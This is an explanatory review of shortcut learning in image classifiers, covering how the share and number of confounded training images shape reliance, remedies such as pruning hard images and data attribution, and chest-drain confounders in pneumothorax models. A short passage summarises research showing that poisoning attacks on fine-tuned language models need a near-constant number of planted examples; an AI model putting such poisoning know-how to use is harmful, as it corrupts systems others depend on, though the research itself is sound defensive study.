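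Bissoto and colleagues describe low levels of bias as the most problematic. That seems too strong if they mean the harm from any one confounder, since the harm grows in a straight line with the imbalance and is small when the imbalance is small. For an ideal classifier, a square at 52% moves an undecided prediction from 50% to 52%. Their better argument is that people are unlikely to notice imbalances this small, and that a dataset may contain many of them.

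The harm also depended on the test pictures having squares in the familiar colours. On pictures with no squares, or with squares in new colours, performance barely changed with the training bias. In the ImageNet tasks, the slopes were 0.13 and 0.14 for these two tests, compared with 1.17 and 1.22 (ignoring sign) when the familiar colours were present. The networks had learned the objects about equally well at every level of bias and added the square's contribution when one was present. They relied slightly less on the squares when the pictures showed kinds of object missing from training, such as sunflowers for a network trained only on orchids, poppies and roses. Bissoto and colleagues had expected the opposite.

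### Graded artefacts in skin-lesion photographs

Photographs of skin lesions contain many real confounders, including rulers, hair, ink marks, gel bubbles and the dark corners that some instruments leave. Researchers cannot easily add or remove these, but they can choose which photographs to train on. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) introduced "trap sets", which split a collection so that the correlation between artefacts and diagnosis reverses between the training and test sets. Models scored very well on the training and validation images but failed on the test images.

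Bissoto, Barata and colleagues made the severity adjustable in *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022). Their scale runs from 0, a random split of the photographs, to 1, the full trap. These are the correlations between three of the seven artefacts and the diagnosis:

| Trap level | Dark corners: training / test | Rulers: training / test | Hair: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
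| 0 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.16 | −0.10 / −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 / −0.13 | 0.25 / −0.07 | −0.19 / 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.36 / −0.44 | 0.35 / −0.34 | −0.28 / 0.30 |

At level 1, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an AUROC of only 0.58 for melanoma. None of the training correlations looks extreme. With classes of equal size, a correlation of 0.36 corresponds to an artefact on 68% of one class and 32% of the other, well within the range of the coloured squares.

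However, several weak confounders can add up to a strong one. If these three artefacts were independent within each class and the classes were equal in size, their contributions to the log-odds would be 0.75, 0.74 and 0.58. In a photograph with dark corners, a ruler and no hair, all three would act in the same direction and total 2.07. A single confounder would need a mix of 89% to 11% to contribute as much. Real artefacts are not fully independent and melanomas are a minority, so this is only a rough guide.

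The trap level changes the test set as well as the training set, so the fall to 0.58 is hard to compare with the other experiments. Any use of the artefacts lowers the test score much more at level 1 than at level 0, so part of the fall would occur even if reliance stayed the same. The coloured squares give a cleaner measurement because the test images did not depend on the training bias.

Bissoto and colleagues also tested the level 1 network on photographs in which they had replaced the skin around the lesion with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame. Its AUROC rose above 0.72 without retraining. As with the squares, the network had learned something useful about the core feature, but the artefacts had been overriding it.

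### Why the effect is steep near the top

Near the top of the range, a small change in the aligned share can have a large effect on an ideal classifier. Raising the share from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to L, raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 2.4, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 more. Each tenfold cut in the misaligned images therefore has about the same effect, even when the share moves by less than one percentage point.

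Training time also responds nonlinearly to the confounder's strength. Qiu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on strings of ones and minus ones, where they could set the confounder's strength and complexity separately, and measured how long the network took to learn the core feature almost perfectly. The time hardly changed with the confounder's strength up to a certain point, then rose abruptly. Simpler confounders caused longer delays, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning.

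Their formula for the remaining pull towards the core feature, 4λ(1 − λ), gives a rough idea of where the bend should be. If training time is inversely proportional to this pull, training takes 1.04 times as long at an aligned share of 60% as at 50%, 1.6 times as long at 80%, 2.8 times at 90%, 5.3 times at 95% and 25 times at 99%. On this calculation, the delay becomes serious somewhere between 80% and 90%. The formula assumes that the network has already learned the confounder, so it leaves out the early part of training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the rise is abrupt because the confounder must be fairly strong before its initial pull exceeds that of the core feature, and because what a network has learned about a strong confounder is harder for it to discard.

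This threshold is in training time and may not appear in the final result. In these experiments the network received fresh examples throughout, and it eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 99%. With a limited dataset, the delay led to worse performance. A developer who stops training at a fixed point would see accuracy drop sharply at some confounded share, while one who has more data and trains for longer might see the drop only at a much higher share or not at all.

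A sweep on photographs has the same shape. Truong and Truong, in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own border colour, and varied how often a training picture had the right colour for its class. They tested the networks on pictures with no border:

| Training pictures with the right border colour | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
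| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

Accuracy fell by about three points as the confounded share rose from 50% to 80%, and by 48 points as it rose from 95% to 100%. At 100% the network did no better than guessing among ten classes. The 50% row is not a neutral baseline, because with ten classes a colour that is right half the time is still strong evidence. The small drop between 50% and 80% is consistent with the coloured-squares results, in which removing the squares also did little harm at training biases up to 80.

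Accuracy at the 95% share also depended on the training settings. Truong and Truong kept that share fixed and varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Accuracy without borders was 58% to 69% with the weakest penalties, 55% to 58% with moderate ones and 26% to 44% with the strongest. In their theory, a moderate penalty should eventually move a network off the shortcut, but accuracy here was highest with the weakest penalties. Changing the penalty could shift accuracy by ten percentage points or more, even with the same pictures.

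### What a few misaligned images change

The steepness also means that a small number of misaligned images can make a large difference. The older benchmark results come from Nam, Cha and colleagues, who varied the misaligned share from 5% down to 0.5% in *Learning from Failure* (2020). In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit usually has its own colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each kind of object usually has its own type of image damage, such as blur or noise. These are the accuracies of ordinary training on misaligned test images:

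| Misaligned share in training | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.2% | 39.4% |
| 2% | 58.1% | 22.7% |
| 1% | 44.8% | 14.2% |
| 0.5% | 28.2% | 10.5% |

A misaligned share of 5% weakened the shortcut a great deal but was far from enough to remove it. Accuracy remained well below the 96.4% for digits and 80.0% for objects reached with training sets that had no link between confounder and label. For the digits, each doubling of the misaligned share added roughly 13 to 17 points. For the objects, the first doubling added less than four points and later ones added more. A plausible reason is that a few hundred exceptions are enough to teach a network something about digits, while photographs of objects vary too much for that.

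MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 0.5% is about 300 images, or 30 per digit, and 5% is about 3,000. Nam and colleagues changed the share and the number of exceptions together, so their table cannot separate the two effects. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that the share has an effect of its own by duplicating only aligned images.

The same nominal share can also give quite different results. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) reports a classifier that reached about 90% test accuracy on Colored MNIST after ten passes through the data, with 5% of the images misaligned. Nam and colleagues had reported 77.6% for ordinary training on a balanced test set at that share. The 90% classifier was supposed to be biased. Its training method gave less weight to images that were difficult for it, and the researchers had to stop training after one pass to keep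 it from learning the digits. The two versions of the dataset may differ in detail, but the classifier that was supposed to be biased scored about 12 points higher, so none of these results should be attributed to the share alone.

Newer work shows that ordinary training leaves much of the available information unused. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tested a method that changes how much each training image counts. On coloured digits, the method's worst-group accuracy was 98.4% when 20% of the training images were misaligned, 97.3% at 5% and 95.1% at 1%. The set-up differs from the 2020 one, but such a small decline suggests that having 1% of images misaligned can be enough to learn the digits well if training makes full use of them.

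With a pretrained network, the first few exceptions again make the largest difference. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet, using three different mixes:

| Training pictures with the usual background | Worst-group accuracy, with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, plain grey background |
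|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

In the standard version of this dataset, 240 of the 4,795 pictures (5%) are misaligned. A misaligned share of that size raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 73.8%. The networks recognised the birds about equally well whatever the mix (right-hand column), even when they had never seen a bird on the wrong background.

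A network trained only on birds against plain grey scored 75.2% on the pictures with backgrounds, almost the same as the confounded network's 73.8%, which makes the middle row harder to interpret. The grey-trained network could not have learned a background shortcut, so its errors have other causes, as with the cat and dog models trained without watermarks. The balanced network's 91.9% is a better comparison, because that network was trained on pictures with backgrounds that did not predict the label.

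### Why there is no universal threshold

There is no single safe share of confounded images, if only because the risk also depends on how exclusive the confounder is to one class. A patch on 5% of the dogs does not help distinguish them from ships if 5% of the ships have it too. Many benchmarks avoid this issue by giving every image some version of the confounder, as Colored MNIST does with colour. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) criticises the assumption that every image has a biased feature and adds a category for images with none. Most of the horse pictures without a source tag would belong in that category.

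Even with the same images and the same confounded share, reliance on the confounder depends on what the network has to predict. Nam and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, with colour and digit aligned in 99% of the images. When the networks had to predict the colour, the digit was the confounder, and it barely lowered accuracy because colour is much easier to learn. They scored 99.97% on a balanced test, against 100% after training on unconfounded data. When they had to predict the digit, accuracy was 50.3%, against 96.4% without the confounder. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, confounding lowered accuracy by about one point when the network had to predict the type of corruption and by 57 points when it had to predict the object.

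A larger confounder can also be easier to use. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the class better. Bissoto and colleagues, however, found that the size of their coloured squares made little difference. The most likely explanation is that a bright square at the edge of a photograph is already easy to find at any reasonable size, whereas the circle and the square were otherwise equally easy to find.

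Müller and Berens compared three tasks with the same mix in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), and the differences were large. They trained networks from scratch with 95% of the images aligned and tested them on sets with only 5% aligned:

| Task | Confounder | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high handwritten digit | Thickness of the stroke | 0.95 | 0.88 |
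| Fluid around the lung (CheXpert) | Patient's sex | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Deposits under the retina | Artificial filter imitating scanner noise | 0.92 | 0.74 |

They also varied the confounded share up to 98% and measured how much various correction methods improved on ordinary training. The methods helped little on the digits up to 85%. Gains appeared at around 90% to 93% on the retinal scans, but several methods already helped at 70% to 85% on the chest radiographs. The radiographs were probably affected first because the core evidence was weak, since lung fluid was the hardest of the three targets to predict. An unusually visible confounder cannot explain the result, because sex was the hardest of the three confounders for the networks to detect. All these networks had to predict the confounder as well as the main label, which may have made the shortcut more available than in an ordinary disease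 classifier.

Pretraining seems to reduce reliance on the confounder when the confounded share is highest. With no misaligned images in training, the pretrained network on Waterbirds still had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on images with a handwritten digit above a second picture, and its worst-group accuracy was zero when the digit always matched the label. These tasks differ in more than pretraining, so the comparison is only suggestive, and the sheep classified as cows show that ImageNet pretraining does not always prevent severe reliance.

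Network design also matters. Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks relied more on an easily extracted feature when trained on the same data. But when *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared accuracy on pictures with and without the usual confounders for 357 ImageNet classes, the gap varied 3.1 times as much from class to class as from model to model. Different models also tended to have trouble with the same classes. For a developer with a known confounder, changing the pictures is therefore likely to matter more than changing the architecture, and the safe share of confounded pictures has to be measured on the dataset in question.

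## How few confounded images are enough, and does it matter which ones?

Even 1% of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10 is 50 pictures, so testing different percentages is little help in understanding a confounder that appears on only a handful of images. A patient's name left on a scan, or an unusual background, may be that rare in a real collection. Experiments with so few confounded images show that they can be enough to make a classifier rely on the confounder to some degree, and that the effect depends greatly on which images contain it.

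### One to a hundred images

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) ran the first systematic experiments in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, which each have 50,000 to 60,000 training images. In each dataset, they added a fixed pattern to randomly chosen images from one class and left the other classes unchanged. The number of patterned images ranged from 0 to 5,000, or to 1,000 in CIFAR-10. For each number, they trained five networks from different random starting points.

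They tried seven patterns. Three were small marks and three were random noise over the whole picture, each set increasing in strength, and one resembled the core feature of a different class. They measured reliance with an insertion test. Their "spurious score" is the share of test images on which adding the pattern raises the network's probability for the chosen class by more than 0.1 (one divided by the number of classes). If the pattern raises the probability of "zero" from 0.02 to 0.15 on 300 of 1,000 test digits, and by less than 0.1 on the rest, the score is 30%.

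With the strongest noise pattern, three patterned images raised the score significantly compared with none, for both tested classes in all three collections. In some cases, one image out of 60,000 was enough.

Few real confounders look like strong noise over a whole image, and networks needed more images to learn weaker patterns. Across the seven patterns, the average score rose with how much the pattern changed the pixels, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98. Simple fully connected networks needed fewer than 100 images to learn the strongest of the small marks, and a small convolutional network needed somewhat more. Larger convolutional networks (ResNets and VGG-16) barely learned it. The larger networks were trained only on CIFAR-10 and the simpler ones only on digits and clothes, so the difference may be partly due to the images.

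Accuracy on ordinary test images did not reveal the shortcut, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% on the digits and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10, whatever the pattern and however many training images had it. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images of the other classes, accuracy dropped even for networks trained without it, so part of the loss is not due to a shortcut. Accuracy began to fall further when around 10 to 100 training images had the pattern, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the set.

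They also tested natural confounders using NICO++, a dataset that labels each photograph with an object and a setting, such as "autumn", "grass" or "dim". In each trial they removed one setting from the training data, then put back a few photographs of a single object in that setting. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and counted how many test photographs of other objects in that setting it misclassified as that object. Ten photographs had a significant effect in five of the nine trials. Chance alone would produce a significant result in about one trial in twenty, so the effect is real, but it depends on the object and the setting.

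Evidence that a single image can matter is weaker. In *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) put the name "JOHN" in the corner of one CheXpert chest radiograph and covered the same corner with a black rectangle in the others. In six of ten training runs, adding the name to other images significantly raised the predicted probability of that radiograph's label, but the average rise was only 0.7 percentage points. In CIFAR-10, a small letter "A" on one picture had a significant effect in 46 of 100 runs, with an average rise of three percentage points.

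Those percentages may overstate how often the networks learned anything from the single image. The test compares each network's output on images with and without the name, but includes no network trained without the name. New text in a corner may slightly raise or lower any network's output, and with enough test images even a tiny change is statistically significant. About half the runs could therefore show a rise without any memorisation.

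An earlier study from the same group, *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (Hartley and Tsaftaris, 2022), used a better control, comparing the letter with random patches of the same size. In the five strongest of 100 cases on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the letter raised the label's probability by four to six points more than a random patch did. In some other cases the letter lowered the probability, and the result for the same image changed with the random seed.

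### Why the effect starts so steeply

Yang and colleagues explain the early rise with a linear regression model. Each input has a core part and a pattern part, both with random noise. The core part has opposite averages in the two classes. The pattern part contains a fixed pattern in a share γ of the positives and in none of the negatives. The model fits a weighted sum of the two parts to targets of +1 and −1 by least squares.

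Let R be the pattern's signal-to-noise ratio, meaning its squared length divided by the variance of the noise in the pattern part, and let C be the same ratio for the core part. With no penalty on large weights and a small γ, solving their equations gives

effect of adding the pattern ≈ (γ/2) × R/(1 + C)

The effect is a change in the model's output, so a change of 2 would move an image all the way from one target to the other. The full solution, with C set to 4, gives these values:

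| Share of positives with the pattern (γ) | Effect, R = 10 | Effect, R = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.040 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.144 |
| 10% | 0.069 | 0.211 |
| 50% | 0.211 | 0.358 |
| 100% | 0.667 | 1.923 |

For the strong pattern, going from no confounded positives to 1% has about as much effect as going from 10% to 50%. For the weak pattern, the first 1% has almost no effect. Yang and colleagues call the early rise a phase transition, although the curve is continuous at zero. The steep part ends by a share of roughly 2/R, which is 0.4% for the strong pattern.

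The signal-to-noise ratio matters because any weight on the pattern part also adds that part's noise to every prediction. If those pixels hardly vary in ordinary images, a large weight adds almost no noise, and a handful of confounded images is enough to make it worthwhile. A mark in the corner of an MNIST digit is close to this extreme, because the background is otherwise black. The core ratio C matters because clear core evidence leaves little error for the pattern to remove. Lowering C from 4 to 0.25 makes the initial rise four times as steep.

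Yang and colleagues also used neural networks to test two remedies suggested by the model: adding noise to the training inputs, which lowers R, and weight decay. At well-chosen settings, both reduced the spurious score with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but neither removed the effect completely.

### Hard images have the largest effect

Yang and colleagues chose the patterned images at random. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) asked in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* whether some images matter more than others.

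The first experiment used a classifier that sorts CelebA faces into male and female. In training, 0%, 10% or 50% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. The classifier did well on women with glasses when nobody in the training images wore them, but its accuracy on these women fell substantially when just 10% of the men did.

They then used CIFAR-10 to control which images had the confounder. First they trained a ResNet-20 on the unmodified pictures and, after ten passes through the data, measured how far its predicted probabilities were from each picture's correct label. The larger the distance, the harder the picture. Next they drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 pictures of one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set) and trained a new network. One version used the hardest 100 pictures in the class, and the other used the easiest. Finally they drew the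 line on every test picture of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first.

The network misclassified almost all of these test pictures when the hard pictures had the line, and almost none when the easy ones had it, even when the line was wider. Between these extremes, the error rate rose faster and faster as the 100 pictures became harder.

The ideal log-odds rule does not predict this difference, since a line found in only one class is conclusive evidence for that class whichever pictures have it. Gradient descent offers a better explanation. Easy pictures soon stop contributing to training, so they no longer strengthen the network's use of the line, while a hard picture keeps producing a large error until the network either uses the line or memorises the picture. The training curves fit this explanation. When the line was on easy pictures, the network relied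 on it in the first half of training and largely stopped in the second, whereas its reliance stayed the same or grew when the line was on hard pictures.

Some hard pictures may be hard because they look like another class or have the wrong label, which could also help explain the size of the effect. If a picture labelled "cat" looks like a dog and has a line through it, the network learns that dog-like pictures with lines are cats, and it is then tested on dogs with lines. The near-total failure may therefore be less likely when a confounder appears on typical images.

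Mulchandani and Kim repeated the experiment on text with BERT, a pretrained language model. The task, MultiNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 training examples labelled as contradictions, then tested the model on examples of the other two classes with the same word added. Worst-group accuracy was 67.42% with no added words in training, 55.22% when the 100 examples were easy and 1.04% when they were hard. The 12-point loss from easy examples contradicts their broader claim that such examples do not contribute to the shortcut.

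Hartley and Tsaftaris found much less connection between difficulty and reliance. They measured difficulty by self-influence, which is how much training on an image changes the network's prediction for that same image. Self-influence correlated with learning the letter on MNIST (0.43), but not on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. Adding the letter to a very easy image also made it about as influential as a hard one. But they put the letter on only one image at a time, so the effects were small and varied from seed to seed, and only a strong relationship would have been detectable. The experiments with 100 images are better evidence.

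### Removing the hard images

If a few hard images cause most of the reliance, removing them should remove most of it. Mulchandani and Kim tested this on the CelebA faces. Removing the hardest 10% of the images of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, with no significant drop in overall accuracy. Removing the easiest images instead did not help, even when they removed 97% of the men with glasses. Their training set had 2,500 such images, so the remaining 3% would be 75 images, and these did more harm than the 2,250 left after removing the hardest 10%.

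A developer who does not know about the glasses cannot pick out those images directly. Whether that matters depends, according to Mulchandani and Kim, on how strong the confounder is:

- If it is weak, as in the CelebA example, it has little effect on how hard an image is to learn. Confounded images are then spread evenly from easy to hard, and removing the hardest images in each class removes the harmful ones along with some harmless ones. This needs no group labels (labels that record which images have the confounder).
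- If it is strong, it makes its own images easy, so the hardest images are mostly misaligned ones, which the network needs in order to learn the core feature. The developer then needs group labels, and should remove only the hardest images among those that have the confounder.

The version with group labels raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.81% to 90.93% but lowered average accuracy from 98.10% to 92.48%. The version without labels helped on CelebA faces and on a set of ImageNet photographs in which people and snow led the network to mistake dog sleds for skis.

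Removing hard images without group labels can also do a lot of damage. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained networks on 40% of the data, using the same kind of difficulty score to choose which images to keep. The worst-group accuracies on two of their datasets were almost mirror images:

| Images kept | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour |
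|---|---|---|
| Random 40% | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| Hardest 40% | 74.6% | 38.3% |
| Easiest 40% | 30.2% | 79.0% |

The Waterbirds result fits the rule for strong confounders, because the hardest images there include the misaligned birds. The CelebA result doesn't fit, even though its confounder is gender, which Mulchandani and Kim use as an example of a strong confounder. Under the rule, removing the hardest images without group labels should have lowered worst-group accuracy, but accuracy was 20 points higher than with a random selection.

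Of the ten datasets that Dharmasiri and colleagues tested, hair colour was the only one on which keeping the easiest images beat keeping a random selection. They removed 60% of the data, far more than the small fractions that Mulchandani and Kim recommend, and they chose datasets with known and mostly strong confounders. A developer who knows nothing about the confounder still cannot reliably tell which rule applies. A small validation set with group labels would show whether removing the hardest images had helped.

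Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that the difficulty of the images matters even when the mix of groups stays the same. They built small training sets with a fixed number of images from each group and varied only which images they chose. On Waterbirds and a set of car pictures, choosing the hardest images gave worst-group accuracy no better than choosing at random, and often worse. A balanced training set can therefore still produce a poor classifier if its images are too hard.

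The patterned images have to be removed before training. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of undoing a shortcut in finished networks. They first trained the networks for another 70 passes without the patterned images, and then used influence functions, which estimate how the weights would change if certain images had been absent. Neither method changed the spurious score much, probably because once no training image has the pattern, nothing in the data penalises the network for responding to it.

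### Tracing reliance to particular images

An image's difficulty is only an indirect sign that it causes a model to rely on the confounder. Data attribution is a more direct way to look for the responsible images because it estimates each training image's effect on particular predictions. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) used it to decide which images to remove.

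Jain and colleagues approximate a network's confidence in the correct answer for a test image as a sum of contributions, one from each training image. They estimate the contributions using TRAK, which computes them from the gradients of many networks, typically 100, each trained on half the data. They average the contributions over each group in a small labelled validation set and give more weight to groups on which the classifier does badly. They then remove the training images whose weighted total is negative and retrain from scratch.

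In one test, models classified CelebA faces as young or old after training on a set in which young women and old men outnumbered young men and old women by four to one. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 56.7%. Removing images at random until the groups were equal raised it to 68.5%, while removing images chosen by attribution instead raised it to 75.6%. Balancing removed 30,000 of the 50,000 images, and the attribution method removed only about 10,000.

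Many of the harmful images showed people labelled "young" with grey hair or people labelled "old" with a five o'clock shadow, and many appeared to be mislabelled. This fits the finding about hard images, since mislabelled and unusual faces are hard to classify. Removing the five worst subgroups of this kind raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, about the same as balancing achieved.

Attribution has an advantage over difficulty when the confounder is strong, because it can distinguish hard images that harm the worst group from those that help it. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 87.2% without group labels for the training images. However, it takes a lot of compute because it involves training many networks, and the standard version still needs group labels for the validation set.

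Jain and colleagues also built a version that needs no group labels. It finds test images whose predictions depend on different training images than predictions for the rest of their class do, and groups them together. Worst-group accuracy was 76.0% on the age task and 81.0% on Waterbirds. On ImageNet, this version separated photographs of tench (a freshwater fish) with people in them from those without, and cooked cauliflower from raw, but a person still had to look at the pictures to work out what the groups were.

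### Count or share

Yang and colleagues kept the size of each training set fixed, so the number of patterned images and their share rose together. It is therefore unclear whether ten confounded images would have the same effect in a set of five million as in a set of 50,000.

For a confounder that appears in only one class, there are good reasons to expect the count to matter more than the share. With the earlier correction of half an image and classes of equal size, k confounded images multiply the odds of their class by about 2k + 1, however large the set is. One image multiplies the odds by 3, ten by 21 and a hundred by 201. Training for a fixed number of passes through the data also uses each confounded image the same number of times, however many other images there are. In the regression model, the effect depends only on the share γ, which suggests the opposite, but that model assumes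 unlimited data and so has no count.

The most relevant experiments are about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered examples in a training set. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) compared attacks on image classifiers while keeping the share of altered images at 1% and changing the size of the training set. The attacks' success varied with no consistent trend, so the same percentage can have different effects in datasets of different sizes.

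Work on language models gives clearer evidence that the number of altered examples matters more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo during fine-tuning needed between 50 and 90 altered examples to succeed over 80% of the time, even as the clean data grew a hundredfold. But the number needed rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate was lower, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that with few altered examples, too much clean data eventually weakened the effect.

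Attackers choose triggers that appear nowhere else, but accidental confounders rarely stay exclusive to one class as a dataset grows. If glasses appear only among men in a small set of faces, a larger set will eventually include women with glasses. Such counterexamples should weaken the effect of a few confounded images, and the confounder's relative frequency in the two classes then matters more than the number of confounded images. If the extra images all lack the confounder, they may do little to weaken its effect.

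Tests on pretrained models are still limited. The NICO++ and CelebA experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the text experiment used BERT, so pretraining on that scale does not prevent a network from learning a confounder from a few examples. Both models are small by current standards. The experiment is hard to define for large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that their pretraining does not involve predicting one label from a fixed set, so there is no class in which to count the confounded images. A developer who fine-tunes such a model as an ordinary classifier does have classes, and could repeat the test with 100 hard and 100 easy images.

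## How common are confounders in medical image datasets, and what have they done to classifiers?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose which images contained the confounder. In medical datasets, this depends on how hospitals treat patients, which machines they use and how researchers assemble the dataset. Few studies have measured how often confounders appear in these datasets. Chest drains are the best-documented case because several groups have labelled them in public datasets.

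### Chest drains

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tested a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, which treats the condition. The radiologist then checked all the positive test images for drains and found them in about 80%. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. The overall figure hides the network's poorer performance on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis because a pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

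The 80% may be too high. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used a later set of labels by non-experts, in which 1,692 of the 2,665 positive test images (63%) had a drain. That figure fits the earlier AUROCs better. If the AUROCs for positives with drains (0.94) and without drains (0.77) were calculated against the same negatives, the overall AUROC of 0.87 is their average, weighted by the number of positives in each group. This means roughly 60% of the positives had a drain.

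The share of positive images with a confounder also means little without the share of negative images with one, which most studies leave out. In the data that Pedersen and colleagues used, an automatic detector found drains on 10,494 of 22,931 negative test images, or 46%. Negative images can show drains because doctors also use them for other problems around the lung, and may leave them in after the lung has re-expanded. The shares among positives and negatives give an odds ratio of about 2, compared with 36 in the hypothetical table, so a drain would be only weak evidence of pneumothorax in this test set. The detector is not very reliable, though. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found drains in three that it had labelled drain-free.

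Other groups have found similar gaps in performance:

- Murali and colleagues trained their own DenseNet-121 on the NIH images.
- Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, had two data-science students label drains in CheXpert. They trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on both collections.
- Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, compared their own system with two published networks, CheXNet and tCheXNet. Of the 195 pneumothoraces in their test set, 156 had a drain (80%).

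| Classifier and test images | AUROC, positives with drains | AUROC, positives without drains |
|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, NIH | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Murali and colleagues, NIH | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, NIH | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| CheXNet, tested by Graf and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| tCheXNet, tested by Graf and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.79 |
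| System built by Graf and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Graf and colleagues also cite a study by Majkowska and colleagues in which over 70% of the positive cases had a drain. Sensitivity, the share of true cases the classifier detects, fell by 13.2% on images without a drain.

In the two rows for Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, the same networks were tested on another hospital's images. AUROC fell by only four points for pneumothoraces with drains but by 11 points for those without. Drains look much the same everywhere, so a network that has learned to detect them can still do so at a new hospital. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images narrowed the gap only from 10 points to 8 on CheXpert and from 17 to 16 on the NIH images.

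A gap like this could still arise without a shortcut, since undrained collapses may be smaller. Images of patients with no pneumothorax are a better test, because the size of a collapse can't explain a high score. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the predicted probability of pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present, in patients with and without the disease and in both datasets studied. A drained lung may still show traces of the earlier collapse, but these seem unlikely to account for the whole effect.

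*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent case with the same pattern. An AI coding agent built a pneumothorax classifier from the NIH images, and 40% of its false positives were on images with drains, when about 16% would be expected if drains played no role. After a clinician pointed out the problem, the agent built a corrected version, and the share fell to 19%. AUROC on drain-free images rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on SIIM-ACR and from 0.70 to 0.90 on radiographs from a hospital in Nagoya. The corrections included some general-purpose regularisation, so reduced reliance on drains may not explain all of the improvement, but the first classifier had clearly failed to use a lot of the useful information in the images.

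The system built by Graf and colleagues shows that a large gap can be avoided. Their test set had only 39 positives without drains, so the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03, but the two published networks did clearly worse on the same images. The system crops each image to the lungs and was trained partly on about 25,000 radiographs from a private collection. Cropping can't fully explain the result, because one component that used only four small patches of lung still had a gap, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.88.

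### Large pretrained encoders

Newer medical classifiers often start from an encoder trained on many radiographs and their written reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, and all six did worse on images without drains.

Pedersen and colleagues looked more closely at one of them, MedCLIP. They froze its image encoder and used the NIH images to train linear classifiers on its output and intermediate layers. The final classifier had an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without them.

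That small gap does not rule out reliance on drains. Each AUROC compares positives and negatives with the same drain status, whereas the figures in the table compare each group of positives with a common set of negatives. Adding a large fixed amount to the score of every image with a drain would therefore leave both AUROCs unchanged. The harm would appear only when drain-free positives were compared with negatives that have drains.

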